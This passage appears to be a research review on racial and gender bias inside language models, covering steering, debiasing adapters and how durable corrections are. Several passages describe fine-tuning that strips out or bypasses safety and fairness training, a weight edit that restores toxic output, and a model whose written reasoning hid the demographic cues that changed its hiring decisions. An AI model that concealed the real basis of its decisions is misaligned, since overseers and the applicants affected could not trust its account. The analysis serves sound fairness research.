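| Black-named, denied | White names | Denial to approval | Little |

The large effect appeared only when they steered in layers 18 to 24. Steering in early or late layers did little.

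Tripathy and Buckmann call the effect asymmetric and interpret it as a directional bias that tests of the answers can't reveal. But most of the table follows from the simple assumption that moving towards Black names makes approval less likely and moving towards White names makes it more likely. Steering towards Black names should then overturn approvals and leave denials in place, while steering towards White names should leave approvals in place. The only surprise is that steering denied Black-named applications towards White names rarely produced approvals. Many of those applicants may have had such poor credit that even strong steering wasn't enough.

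In the table's control test, pushing approved applications just as hard towards White names mostly left them approved, so Gemma doesn't simply deny everyone when something disturbs its hidden states.

The researchers repeated the tests on two other instruction-tuned models. Both treated the groups equally in their answers, but their internal difference grew across layers. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering was again one-sided, but it worked best on Black-named applications and in later layers. A bank that tested only the layers and the direction that matter in Gemma could miss the effect in Qwen.

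In Llama-3.1-8B, steering produced no reliable reversals. At the layers where it had an effect, the combined probability of "A" and "B" fell below one half, so the model was no longer clearly answering the question. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest the model's smaller size may be the reason. The result may also be a sign that steering this strong can break a model instead of revealing how it works.

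### Checks on the racial signal

Steering in Gemma's late layers had no effect, so the large difference there might have been noise. To check, the researchers took μ from layers 40 to 46 and added it at layer 24. With the vector from layer 46, a strength of 10 was enough to reverse all 32 approvals. They conclude that the late layers carry a signal that matters for the decision.

The vector from layer 46 is much longer than the one from layer 24, so the same strength gives a much harder push and the comparison isn't entirely fair. Rescaling the vectors to equal length would show whether the late layers' direction is more effective.

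The placebo test has a similar weakness. The researchers built new pairs in which both names came from the same racial group. The average difference was much smaller and reversed far fewer decisions, which suggests that swapping any two names isn't enough to produce the original result. But if the names in each pair are drawn at random from one list, their differences tend to cancel out in the average. The placebo vector is then almost bound to be short, and a short vector has less effect at any given strength. A stricter test would scale the placebo vector to the length of the racial one.

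Tripathy and Buckmann also searched for features that represent race. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, ideally each with one recognisable meaning. They used dictionaries of about 16,000 entries at four layers and looked for features that varied with the applicant's race after accounting for credit score, income and the other details. None of the features they found had a recognisable connection to race.

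The racial information may be spread over many features, or the dictionaries may be too small to isolate it. The difference could also partly reflect something else about the names, such as how common they are. Whatever the reason, the bank couldn't fix Gemma by finding a "race feature" and switching it off.

In a separate experiment, a LoRA with only 5,888 trainable weights created a racial gap in Gemma's approvals. This shows how fragile equal treatment can be, but it is weaker evidence of a hidden bias, because such training only requires that the model can tell the names apart.

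### Is a hidden difference a bias?

The main weakness of the steering result is that the pushes were much larger than the natural difference. Even the weakest was five times as large, and if μ is about 1% of the size of a hidden state, a push of 40 times μ is about 40%. In effect, the matched applications already test the natural difference, because a different name shifts the hidden states at every layer by the real amount. Changing the name altered 22 of 1,500 decisions, almost equally in both directions.

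Suppose, as a rough approximation, that the effect of steering is proportional to its strength. If a strength of 40 is just enough to overturn a typical approval, the natural difference would reduce the margin by which Gemma approved the application by only one-fortieth. On this account, the name has a very small effect on the decision, which steering magnifies, and Gemma doesn't need a special mechanism to suppress race. The real effect may well not be proportional, but the published results don't rule this explanation out.

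Strong steering can also create hidden states that no real input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, examined three common kinds of intervention, including ones based on average differences, and found that all three moved hidden states outside the model's natural range. This can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W, and the unnatural part v satisfies Wv = 0, then

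W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

and the layer's output is the same as before. But the unnatural part can also activate a pathway that the model never normally uses. The worst case for a researcher is a pathway that happens to produce exactly the expected behaviour. The steered Gemma might deny applicants by a route that no real application would ever trigger.

These cases are hard to tell apart. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network, nobody knows independently which interventions succeed for the right reason. So if changing a direction reverses a decision, that shows only that the direction can affect the answer, not that the model uses it.

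A representation of race counts as a bias in underwriting only if it is linked to the judgement of creditworthiness, and Tripathy and Buckmann acknowledge that demographic information may have legitimate uses. The bank could look for that link without steering by computing the average difference between the hidden states of strong and weak applications, then checking whether μ points partly in the same direction. If the two were at right angles, the model might only be telling the names apart. An overlap would suggest that the model associates race with credit risk, but the bank would still need a causal test to show that the overlap affects the model's decisions.

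The most cautious reading of the mortgage study is that Gemma weakly associates Black names with denial, and that a name alone hardly triggers the association. That would still concern the bank, because real files can contain stronger cues than a name, such as a neighbourhood or a letter written in dialect.

### Inside a model with a debiasing adapter

The mortgage study has no before-and-after comparison. The base version of Gemma approved every application regardless of credit risk, so Tripathy and Buckmann couldn't tell whether instruction tuning had suppressed a bias in lending decisions or whether there had never been one. They also didn't test a debiasing adapter, so their result applies to adapters only by analogy.

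Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, provide more direct evidence. They trained rank-128 LoRA adapters to reduce gender bias in three instruction-tuned models, using more than 12,000 examples adapted from five bias datasets. They then gave each model prompts with no hint of gender, such as "My friend is an electrician", and collected 60 continuations per occupation. The score for each occupation is

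(female continuations − male continuations) / all continuations

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the score for electricians moved from −0.90 to −0.17, while general ability hardly changed. The adapter worked less well in Mistral.

For the same prompts, the researchers measured how far each hidden state lay along a gender direction, which they computed from word pairs such as "man" and "woman". In Llama, the spread between occupations shrank after training but remained wider than random directions would produce, and the occupations stayed in much the same order. The adapted model's hidden states matched the original model's biased answers about as well as the original model's own hidden states did. The paper's title slightly overstates the result, since the encoded bias did fall, though much less than the bias in the answers.

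Bouchouchi and colleagues also tested whether the direction affects what the model writes, by removing it from the hidden states at every layer. If v is the direction, with length 1, each hidden state h becomes

h − (h · v)v

The score measures how strongly the model separates occupations by gender, where 0 means no separation. Removing the gender direction from the original Llama lowered this score from 0.44 to 0.08, about as low as the adapter did. Because the method removes a component instead of multiplying it by 40, it is less likely to produce extreme states. But it may also make the model less able to write "he" or "she" at all, which would lower the score without weakening the link between occupation and gender.

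When a prompt invited old-fashioned gender roles, the adapted models were about as biased as before, or more so. This evidence is ambiguous, because even an unbiased model could describe outdated attitudes when asked to. The results on ordinary writing tasks are more worrying. The adapter reduced Llama's score from 0.28 to 0.08 in short reading texts for English learners, but it didn't reduce the bias in bedtime stories. Similarly, an adapter that equalises the bank's approvals might leave bias in the letters that explain its denials.

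These adapters were also added to instruction-tuned models, so the experiment can't show what came from pretraining. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, made that comparison for models that process images as well as text. They generated pictures of workers whose gender wasn't visible and asked four models to guess the worker's gender. The models called hairdressers male 88% to 97% of the time, although 92% of American hairdressers are women.

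Inside the models, however, the middle-layer hidden states for several occupations, including hairdresser and florist, were closer to female words than to male ones. This leaning faded or reversed before the answer, while no male leaning faded in the same way. The base version of Qwen2-VL-7B showed a milder form of the same pattern, so pretraining seems to have created it and later training seems to have strengthened it.

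Marin-Llobet and colleagues included a control that the mortgage study lacks. Adding a female direction to the hidden states changed a guess from male to female, while adding a matched random vector didn't. But their result doesn't carry over directly to written loan files. When the models received only an occupation's name and no image, the female signal grew stronger in the late layers.

### Bypassed, not deleted

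Experiments on toxic language show in more detail how training can change a model's answers without removing what produced them. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, a small, older model. They treated the output of each feed-forward sub-layer as a sum over its neurons:

m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

Each v is a fixed vector stored in the weights, and each m measures how strongly its neuron responds to the current hidden state. Lee and colleagues found that some of these vectors make insults and swear words more likely.

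The researchers then trained the model with DPO on about 6,000 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. The average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, yet the toxic vectors hardly changed. Training had shifted the hidden states slightly, so the neurons holding those vectors responded less. A small direct edit to the weights brought toxicity back to its original level, which confirms that the model could still produce toxic text.

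*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) tested this account on GPT-2 medium and three newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and found it incomplete. Setting only the toxic neurons in the original models to respond as they did after training reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the drop in toxicity, depending on the model. Most of the effect came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. Slightly more than half of these shifts moved the hidden state away from toxicity and the rest moved it towards toxicity, so the improvement was a small net difference between large opposing effects.

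The two groups agree that the toxic vectors survive training. The correction by Yang and colleagues suggests that anyone inspecting a debiased model may have no short list of neurons to check. That finding may not carry over directly to adapters. DPO penalises a model for straying from its original behaviour, and Lee and colleagues suspect that this penalty kept the changes small and spread out. They contrast their result with experiments on artificial tasks, where fine-tuning without such a penalty added a "wrapper" in the late layers. With LoRA, the old vectors remain because the base weights are frozen. The bank needs to know whether any realistic application still activates them.

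### When fine-tuning changes the mechanism

Fine-tuning can also strengthen a mechanism already in the base model. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied a simple task in Llama-7B. The prompt lists which object is in each of seven boxes, then asks what one box contains. Llama-7B answered correctly 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing.

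The researchers looked for the model's circuit for this task, the small set of components that carries it out, and found 72 attention heads, the units that make up the attention sub-layers. Some of these heads locate the right object in the text, and others retrieve it. When the researchers replaced the output of each head outside this circuit with its average, accuracy was still 66%.

Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised accuracy on the box task to 82%, both with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. The same 72 heads alone reached 73% in the LoRA model and 72% in the fully fine-tuned one, while random sets of heads scored about 1%. The fine-tuned models' own circuits were larger, at 175 heads, but they included nearly all the original heads, and the added heads did the same jobs as the original ones. When the researchers copied the output of the fetching heads from a fine-tuned model into the base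 model, the base model did as well as the fine-tuned one.

Prakash and colleagues caution that they studied only one task. They also traced only attention heads and left every feed-forward layer running, so they could have missed new mechanisms in those layers. The base model was already fairly good at the task, so training could build on an existing ability.

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters on tasks that the base models did badly, such as arithmetic with larger numbers and finding least common multiples. They then compared the models' circuits at successive points in training. The circuits' components stayed mostly the same, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much as the components did. Most of the changes in connections were in the middle layers, and the early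 layers hardly changed.

Some of this rewiring may be an artefact of the method. A circuit here is the 5% of connections with the highest importance scores, so a tiny change can move a connection near the cut-off into or out of the circuit. But the rewiring seems at least partly real, because when Wang and colleagues gave higher-rank adapters to the layers whose connections had changed most, performance improved by an average of 2.46% over ordinary LoRA of similar size.

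The two sets of results are compatible if fine-tuning reuses a mechanism that already works and changes the circuit when the model does the task poorly. Stereotypes are more like the box task than the arithmetic, because the base model has already learned them well. If past loan decisions link neighbourhood to risk, training on them will probably strengthen whatever circuit already makes that link. A debiasing adapter instead has to stop the model from using a mechanism that works, and neither circuit study tested that.

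## Should a correction remove group information or use it?

A debiasing module can either make the model unable to tell groups apart, as adversarially trained gates are meant to do, or help it recognise a group and treat it properly. If the bank took the first approach, it would want typically Black and typically White names to have the same effect on the hidden states. Under the second, the model should detect the name but not use it in the decision.

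### The case for removal

The best argument for removing group information is that a model can't act on a difference it doesn't represent. Removal should therefore work regardless of the prompt, while an instruction to be fair has to work with every kind of file and every wording.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, compared the two approaches in hiring. They gave models matched CVs and instructions not to discriminate. The instructions worked in simple prompts but failed when the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, always in favour of Black or female candidates. This bias was not visible in the models' written reasoning. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the demographic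 signal changed, without mentioning race or gender in its reasoning.

To remove the signal, the researchers computed the average hidden state for each group at every layer, using a separate set of invented scenarios. They turned the difference between the averages into a direction u with length 1. If b is the midpoint between the two groups along u, each hidden state h becomes

h − (h · u − b)u

This puts every applicant at the same point along u, halfway between the groups. The method involves no training, but the correction has the form of a tiny adapter because it adds a term computed from h. With one direction for race and another for gender, the bias fell below 2.5% in every test and usually below 1%. On MMLU, two of the four models lost less than half a point, while Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7 points.

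Deleting names from the files is a much weaker form of removal, because other details reveal the group. Karvonen and Marks added an alumni network membership to anonymous CVs, from either a historically Black college such as Howard or a mostly White one such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. The internal correction removed most of this gap too, even though the researchers had derived it from other signals, so the college probably affected the decision through the model's representation of race.

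A proxy can also affect decisions without the model representing anyone's race. If the underwriting model has learned from past files to associate a certain postcode with risk, it can deny people because they live there. Neutralising the race direction would leave those denials in place, even if most of the people affected were Black.

### Questions in which the group matters

Removing group information also fails when the right answer depends on the group. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the legal example of a shop that bans headwear. The shop could refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap but not a hijab, because US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religion. Other examples concern which religious group could more reasonably claim asylum from a particular country. The paper also cites medical research showing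 that models that don't take race into account can be worse at correcting for racial disparities than models that do.

Their benchmark has 16,000 questions, half of which call for distinguishing between two groups. The model can choose either group or answer that there is no relevant difference. Difference awareness is the share of the first half on which it picks the right group. Contextual awareness checks whether it also singles out groups when it shouldn't:

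A / (A + F)

Here A is the number of times the model correctly picks a group, and F is the number of times it picks one when it should treat the groups alike. With 600 correct picks out of 1,000 and 200 false ones out of another 1,000, difference awareness is 0.6 and contextual awareness is 0.75. A model that always answered "no difference" would have a difference awareness of zero but would pass the bank's test with matched names.

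Wang and colleagues found that prompts telling a model to avoid bias lowered difference awareness in nearly every case, even on factual questions. When told to be fair, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged difference awareness raised it but lowered contextual awareness, because the models also began to differentiate between groups where they shouldn't.

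Four of the benchmark's eight question sets contain questions whose answers depend on values, such as whether to try harder to recruit Black Americans into an occupation where they are underrepresented. Wang and colleagues accept that some users will hold different values, so a low score on those sets may reflect a disagreement rather than an error.

### When a model reads "black" as a colour

The best argument for using group information is that a model may need to recognise race to avoid a racial stereotype. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Aligned but Blind* by comparing the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B on 9,232 prompts.

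Each implicit prompt is a short word association test that gives the model two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", and asks it to label one "black" and the other "white". Other pairs contrast pleasant with unpleasant words, or innocence with guilt. The explicit prompts ask whether the model agrees with a statement, for example that black is more related to the grenade and white to the walkman. An unbiased model would score 0% on the explicit prompts, because it would reject every statement, and 50% on the implicit prompts, because it would give "black" the negative word half the time.

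| Llama 3 70B | Explicit bias | Implicit bias |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 49.6% | 64.1% |
| Aligned | 8.1% | 91.4% |

Alignment nearly eliminated the explicit bias but made the implicit bias much worse. Sun and colleagues propose that the aligned model interprets "black" in the implicit prompts as a colour, so the safeguards it learned for race stay inactive. In line with this, telling the model to treat the words purely as colours hardly changed its score (93.6%), while replacing them with names such as DeShawn and Jake lowered it to 38.5%.

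They used activation patching to look for the same pattern inside the smaller Llama 3 8B. They took the hidden state for "black" or "white" from an implicit prompt and inserted it into a question asking whether a masked word refers to race or colour. The score is the change in the probability of "color" minus the change in the probability of "race", so a positive score means the hidden state points towards colour. In the aligned model, the score was 0.188 for the ordinary prompts, 0.189 when the prompt specified colours, and −0.345 for names. In the base model, all three scores were close to zero.

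This is good evidence that the aligned model treats the words as colours, but it also makes the 91.4% harder to interpret. In that case, the model's answers may reflect the common use of black to symbolise evil or death rather than racial bias. Sun and colleagues count an answer as biased if someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, which is a reasonable standard for a public chatbot but less informative about loan decisions. The base model's 49.6% on the explicit prompts is also close to chance, so part of the change may come from alignment teaching the model to answer such questions at all.

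The claim about safeguards remains a hypothesis, because the researchers didn't measure any safeguard directly. There is also some evidence against it, since the aligned 8B model gave biased answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts, where race should be easier to recognise.

### A LoRA adapter that makes race explicit

To test whether recognising race reduces the bias, Sun and colleagues first steered the aligned 8B model by replacing its hidden states for "black" and "white" with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white." Implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Replacing them in early layers worked best, and replacing them after layer 18 had little or no effect.

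They then trained LoRA adapters of rank 4 on 431 examples. Each input used "black" and "white" ambiguously, for instance by asking whether the two get the same consideration in the workplace. The target answer treated them as races and described how White and Black employees experience workplace policies differently. After training, implicit bias was 42.4%, slightly past the neutral 50%.

The adapter may have learned more than what the words mean, because the target answers also discuss discrimination and could have taught it to respond to these words with a statement against bias. Steering, which changed only the hidden states for the two words, removed a little over half of the distance from 50%, while the adapter removed 84%. A control adapter trained on neutral statements about race would show how much of the adapter's effect comes from recognition alone.

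Sun and colleagues also compared adapters in the first 20 of the model's 32 layers with adapters in the last 12. Implicit bias was 42.3% with the early adapter and 58.7% with the late one. They call the early adapter more effective, but the two results are almost equally far from 50%, on opposite sides. The early adapter's advantage is clearer on other measures.

| Layers with LoRA | Explicit bias | Biased answers on BBQ | Questions left unanswered |
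|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 46.5% | 0.7% |
| Early | 11.5% | 26.4% | 3.7% |
| Late | 15.1% | 40.7% | 17.4% |
| All | 0.5% | 31.1% | 16.8% |

The main drawback is that the adapted models sometimes produced positive, relevant text without choosing an answer, even when the question contained enough information to answer it. An underwriting model that failed to decide one application in six would be of little use, even if its other decisions were fair.

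All of this evidence comes from one model family and two ambiguous words. Mortgage files rarely use "black" and "white" this way, and the experiment doesn't show whether an adapter could teach a model to recognise a neighbourhood as a cue for race. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) applies a related idea more broadly. Its method finds neurons that respond to questions about whether a belief is racially biased, then strengthens them while the model writes.

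### Why removal and awareness can both reduce bias

Neutralising race made hiring decisions fairer, while adding race made word associations less stereotyped. Both results make sense if the representation of race plays a different role in each task. In hiring, names and colleges seem to have affected decisions through that representation, so blocking it helped. In the word test, the stereotyped association apparently had another source, and recognising race may have helped the model suppress it.

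Recognition can also lead to overcorrection, and the bank wants no gap in either direction. In the word test, the aligned 70B model gave the negative word to the White name more often than to the Black one, and the hiring models favoured Black candidates when they had information about race. Karvonen and Marks suspected that diversity language in the company description caused the hiring bias, but the bias persisted after they deleted it.

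It could find out which case applies by neutralising the race direction in its own model and rerunning its matched applications. If the approval gap shrinks, the model was using race against one group, and removing that information is the better choice. If the gap grows, the model was probably using race information to offset a bias that enters the decision another way, so removing it would do harm.

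### Removing the stereotype but keeping the fact

Some researchers have tried to remove only the harmful part of the group information. *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2023) introduced DAMA, which edits a model's weights to reduce gender stereotypes. A model should continue "The king laughed because" with "he", since kings are male by definition, but there is no such reason to prefer "he" for a lifeguard.

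To separate the two influences, they used ratings of how strongly each word is linked to a gender by stereotype (x) and by definition (z), and fitted the equation

P("he") − P("she") = s·x + f·z + c

Here s measures the effect of the stereotype, f measures the effect of factual gender, and c measures any general preference for "he". An ideal correction would bring s to zero and leave f unchanged.

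DAMA edits the feed-forward sub-layers in roughly the upper third of the model, apart from the last few layers. The researchers chose these because their tests suggested that they carry stereotypes with less factual gender mixed in. For each sub-layer, they found the directions in its output that best connect stereotyped prompts with gendered pronouns. If P is the matrix that picks out those directions, the output matrix W becomes

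W − PW

In LLaMA 7B, P covers 256 directions, so the change has a rank of at most 256. A LoRA adapter of that rank could store exactly the same edit.

DAMA almost eliminated the stereotype in LLaMA 7B, but it also removed most of the factual gender information. The table also includes 2DAMA and a LoRA adapter that the researchers trained to predict random pronouns after stereotyped prompts. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) introduced 2DAMA, a later version of DAMA designed to protect factual gender information.

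| Model | Stereotype effect (s) | Factual effect (f) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.235 | 0.320 |
| LLaMA 7B with LoRA | 0.144 | 0.261 |
| LLaMA 7B with DAMA | −0.005 | 0.038 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.262 | 0.333 |
| Llama 3 8B with DAMA | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3 8B with 2DAMA | 0.140 | 0.209 |

LoRA kept more of the factual gender information than DAMA, but it also kept more of the stereotype and damaged the model's general ability far more. Perplexity rose from 26.1 to 51.1 with LoRA and to 28.9 with DAMA.

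2DAMA examines each direction separately and keeps those that carry mostly factual gender information. If stereotypes and facts occupied directions at right angles and were independent given the hidden state, removing one would leave the other intact. Limisiewicz and colleagues prove this but consider the conditions unlikely to hold in a real model. In Llama 3 8B, 2DAMA kept 63% of the factual effect, compared with 27% for DAMA, but it also left 53% of the stereotype.

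A correction that removes factual gender can create a new inequality. In Czech, many nouns for professions have male and female forms. In a model that translates from English into Czech, erasure that did not protect factual gender widened the gap in accuracy between these forms from 2.1 to 17.7 points. With a 2DAMA setting that preserved more factual gender, the gap was 7.2 points.

### Can a model learn when groups differ?

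An awareness-based correction has to teach the model when a group is relevant. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models often have this ability but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. They split the task into two prompts, one asking whether the situation justifies treating the groups differently and the next asking for a decision based on that answer. Across ten models and the four value-based sets from Wang and colleagues, this method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 cases.

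But the first step often went wrong. Llama-3-8B classified at least 98.9% of the questions in every set as requiring different treatment, when only half did. Some of the improvement may therefore come from pushing the model to differentiate between groups on every question. Giving the models the correct answer to the first step improved their decisions on two sets but made little difference on the other two.

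*DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA to train this judgement directly. Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with the same tendency, calling group differences relevant in 88.6% of the test questions. Training raised its overall accuracy from 39.0% to 68.8%. Nearly all the gain came from questions where groups should be treated alike. Accuracy on those rose from 11.3% to 72.6%, while accuracy on the other questions stayed at about 65%. Part of the gain came from better formatting, because the original model gave no usable answer to more than a quarter of the questions and those counted as wrong.

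The adapter also helped with 280 open questions about medicine, law, policy and education. The share of responses that handled group differences appropriately rose from 39.8% to 77.5%, and refusals fell from 34.3% to 3.0%.

But the explanations sometimes got worse as the answers improved. Asked whether a Catholic diocese may favour Catholics when hiring a director of religious education, the trained model correctly said yes, then added that Catholics have a superior moral understanding. Pan and colleagues found this problem in 435 of 1,624 test cases. Further training on safer explanations reduced the number to 119, but they created the training data from the same test cases, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones.

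The bank has good reason to try removal first for the approval decision, because matched applicants should get the same answer. If the same system also answers customers' questions about discrimination law, it needs to recognise groups, so the bank should be able to switch the removal module off for that task.

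## Does a correction survive further training and other adapters?

Suppose the bank has an adapter that closes its approval gap. A year later, the bank retrains the system on new loan files, and another team adds an adapter that helps the model read tax returns. Either change could bring the gap back, even if nobody alters the original correction. The risk depends partly on how the correction affected the old behaviour.

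### A thin wrapper over an old ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, studied this in small models whose abilities they had chosen. In one experiment, they trained a transformer to count how often a given letter appears in a string, and the letter was "a" in 99.9% of the counting examples. They then fine-tuned the model to count "b" instead, in some cases using only strings with exactly one more "b" than "a". The model could answer correctly on those strings by counting "a" as before and adding one.

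The fine-tuned model seems to have learned the pattern, because it did well only on strings that followed it. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition to an existing ability a wrapper. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count "a" and made it worse at counting "b". A linear probe could still read the number of "a"s from the hidden states.

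The researchers then trained the fine-tuned model to count "a" again. This took about 3,000 steps, while a model that had learned to count "b" in pretraining needed about 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. When pretraining had included plenty of "b" examples, the old ability returned in 100 to 1,000 steps. The ability therefore returned fastest where fine-tuning had the least to change, and only moderately fast where the wrapper was clearest.

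A second experiment used models that write short children's stories. The researchers fine-tuned them in six ways to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The control model's pretraining data contained no stories with twists. The table shows the percentage of stories with a twist.

| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
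| Six models trained to avoid twists | 12–69% | 44–88% | 50–81% | 75–94% |
| Control, no twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Some of the six had hardly stopped writing twists, so their quick recovery means little. The two that started at 12%, like the control, allow a fair comparison. They reached 44% and 56% after 30 steps, and 69% and 81% after 300. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may be based on only 16 stories, but the advantage over the control is fairly consistent.

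Jain and colleagues infer that ordinary fine-tuning could accidentally remove a model's safety wrapper, but this is a conjecture because they didn't test safety training or social bias. In large models too, an ability can probably disappear from the answers and still be there to relearn. A bias correction is less likely to sit in a dozen neurons, since Yang and colleagues found that training against toxicity made small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. We don't yet know how little training would reactivate the old behaviour after a LoRA correction. The retraining in Jain and colleagues' experiments practised the old ability directly, and training on new loan files would do that only if the files contained the old pattern of denials.

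### Debiasing first and fine-tuning later

In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) tested whether a correction for real bias survives further training. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one task while reducing its bias, then replaced the output head and fine-tuned the whole model on another task with no further correction. The tasks included detecting hate speech, where models tend to flag harmless sentences such as "I am a Muslim".

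The measure of this bias adds up how far the false alarm rate for sentences mentioning each group is from the overall rate. Lower totals are fairer. One dataset came from the social network Gab and the other from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum.

| Final training data | No first stage | Ordinary first stage | Debiased first stage | Debiasing in the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab, after Stormfront | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
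| Stormfront, after Gab | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

The effects of debiasing do transfer, as Jin and colleagues conclude, but about three-quarters of the improvement over having no first stage also appears with an ordinary first stage. That share comes from seeing more hate speech data. In the Gab row, the part due to debiasing is smaller than the variation between training runs. The correction persisted better when both stages used halves of the same Gab dataset, with totals of 21.5 for no first stage, 17.7 for an ordinary one and 10.0 for a debiased one.

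The results for other biases were mixed. After training on a second set of tweets, a model that had been debiased on a first set classified 81.2% of harmless tweets in African American English correctly, compared with 79.0% without the debiasing. For gender, the researchers first debiased a model on occupations and then trained it to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Its performance on stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences differed by 9.3 points. The gap was 10.5 points when the first stage of training didn't include debiasing, and 8.0 points when the first stage was skipped. Correcting several biases in one model was less reliable than correcting one.

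Freezing the debiased model and training only a new head gave mixed results. The bias total fell from 12.2 to 7.8 in the Gab row, but it rose from 6.9 to 8.2 in the Stormfront row, and accuracy on the African American English tweets fell from 81.2% to 64.8%. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen model is less able to learn the new task, so the head relies on simple cues such as group words. Lauscher and colleagues had better results when they froze a debiased BERT, perhaps because they trained a new adapter on top and not just a head.

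Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Debiasing isn't enough!* They debiased seven BERT-like models in three ways, then fine-tuned them on three tasks. Before fine-tuning, all three methods reduced bias on sentence-pair tests. After fine-tuning, the debiased models were generally more biased than the models without debiasing on two tasks, identifying occupations and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They were less biased on rating sentence similarity, which had only 5,700 training examples, while the other tasks each had more than 250,000. In the two models the researchers tracked through training, bias rose with the number of steps, with or without debiasing.

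Kaneko and colleagues present their results as evidence against Jin and colleagues, but the two sets of results conflict less than that suggests. Kaneko and colleagues studied gender, where Jin and colleagues had their weakest result. They also debiased the models on general text, while Jin and colleagues mostly used a task close to the final one. A correction seems to last better when the later training resembles the training that produced it.

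Kaneko and colleagues also point out that a model can learn bias from a task's labels even when the text is harmless. "A nurse is walking" and "A woman is walking" are both harmless sentences, but labeling the first as implying the second teaches the model a stereotype. In loan files, the labels are past decisions, so deleting offensive language from the files would not stop a model from learning a pattern of unfair denials.

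*Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness* (2024) found that fine-tuned models were mostly more biased than the debiased models they started from. It argues that a fine-tuned model will be at least as biased as its debiased starting model, as long as the task data contain any bias. However, *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) found that biases from pretraining can survive fine-tuning even when the fine-tuning data are free of them.

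A later correction can also weaken an earlier one. *HateDebias* (2024) found that correcting hate speech models for one attribute after another tended to leave more bias than correcting for several at once. If the bank corrects for race this year and age next year, it should include the race examples again the second time.

### When the new data look harmless

Safety training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is fragile in the same way. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken this behaviour, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data does. Results on fairness are more relevant to an underwriting model.

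Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion weights on popular collections of ordinary conversations. They used LoRA, two forms of prompt tuning, and IA³. IA³ multiplies some internal signals by learned numbers, much like a gate with the same setting for every input. They discarded broken models and tested the remaining 235.

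Average safety fell by 2.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Fairness declined more. A quarter of the models lost at least 13 percentage points of accuracy on BBQ's ambiguous questions, and a quarter of the Llama models lost at least 30. Accuracy fell most on questions about sexual orientation and nationality. LoRA generally did less damage than prompt tuning, and IA³ caused no significant decline on any of the fairness measures, possibly because it changes the model least. The decline in fairness also depended on the base model and was smallest for Qwen.

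These models had no dedicated debiasing adapter, so the experiment shows how fragile ordinary fairness training is but doesn't test how long a targeted correction lasts. The bank still has reason to repeat its fairness tests after an update unrelated to race or gender.

Checking each training example for bias may not be enough. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned models on examples that were each appropriate in their own setting. Failures on gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, depending on the model, because the models applied behaviour from one setting in another where it was wrong. Similarly, teaching a bank's model when the law requires religious accommodation might make it more willing to consider religion in loan decisions.

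Training a model for medical use often makes it less safe, but not always. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), a version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on medical text did worse than the original on all six safety measures, including demographic fairness. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared more such pairs of models. Safety fell in several medical versions but rose consistently in UltraMedical.

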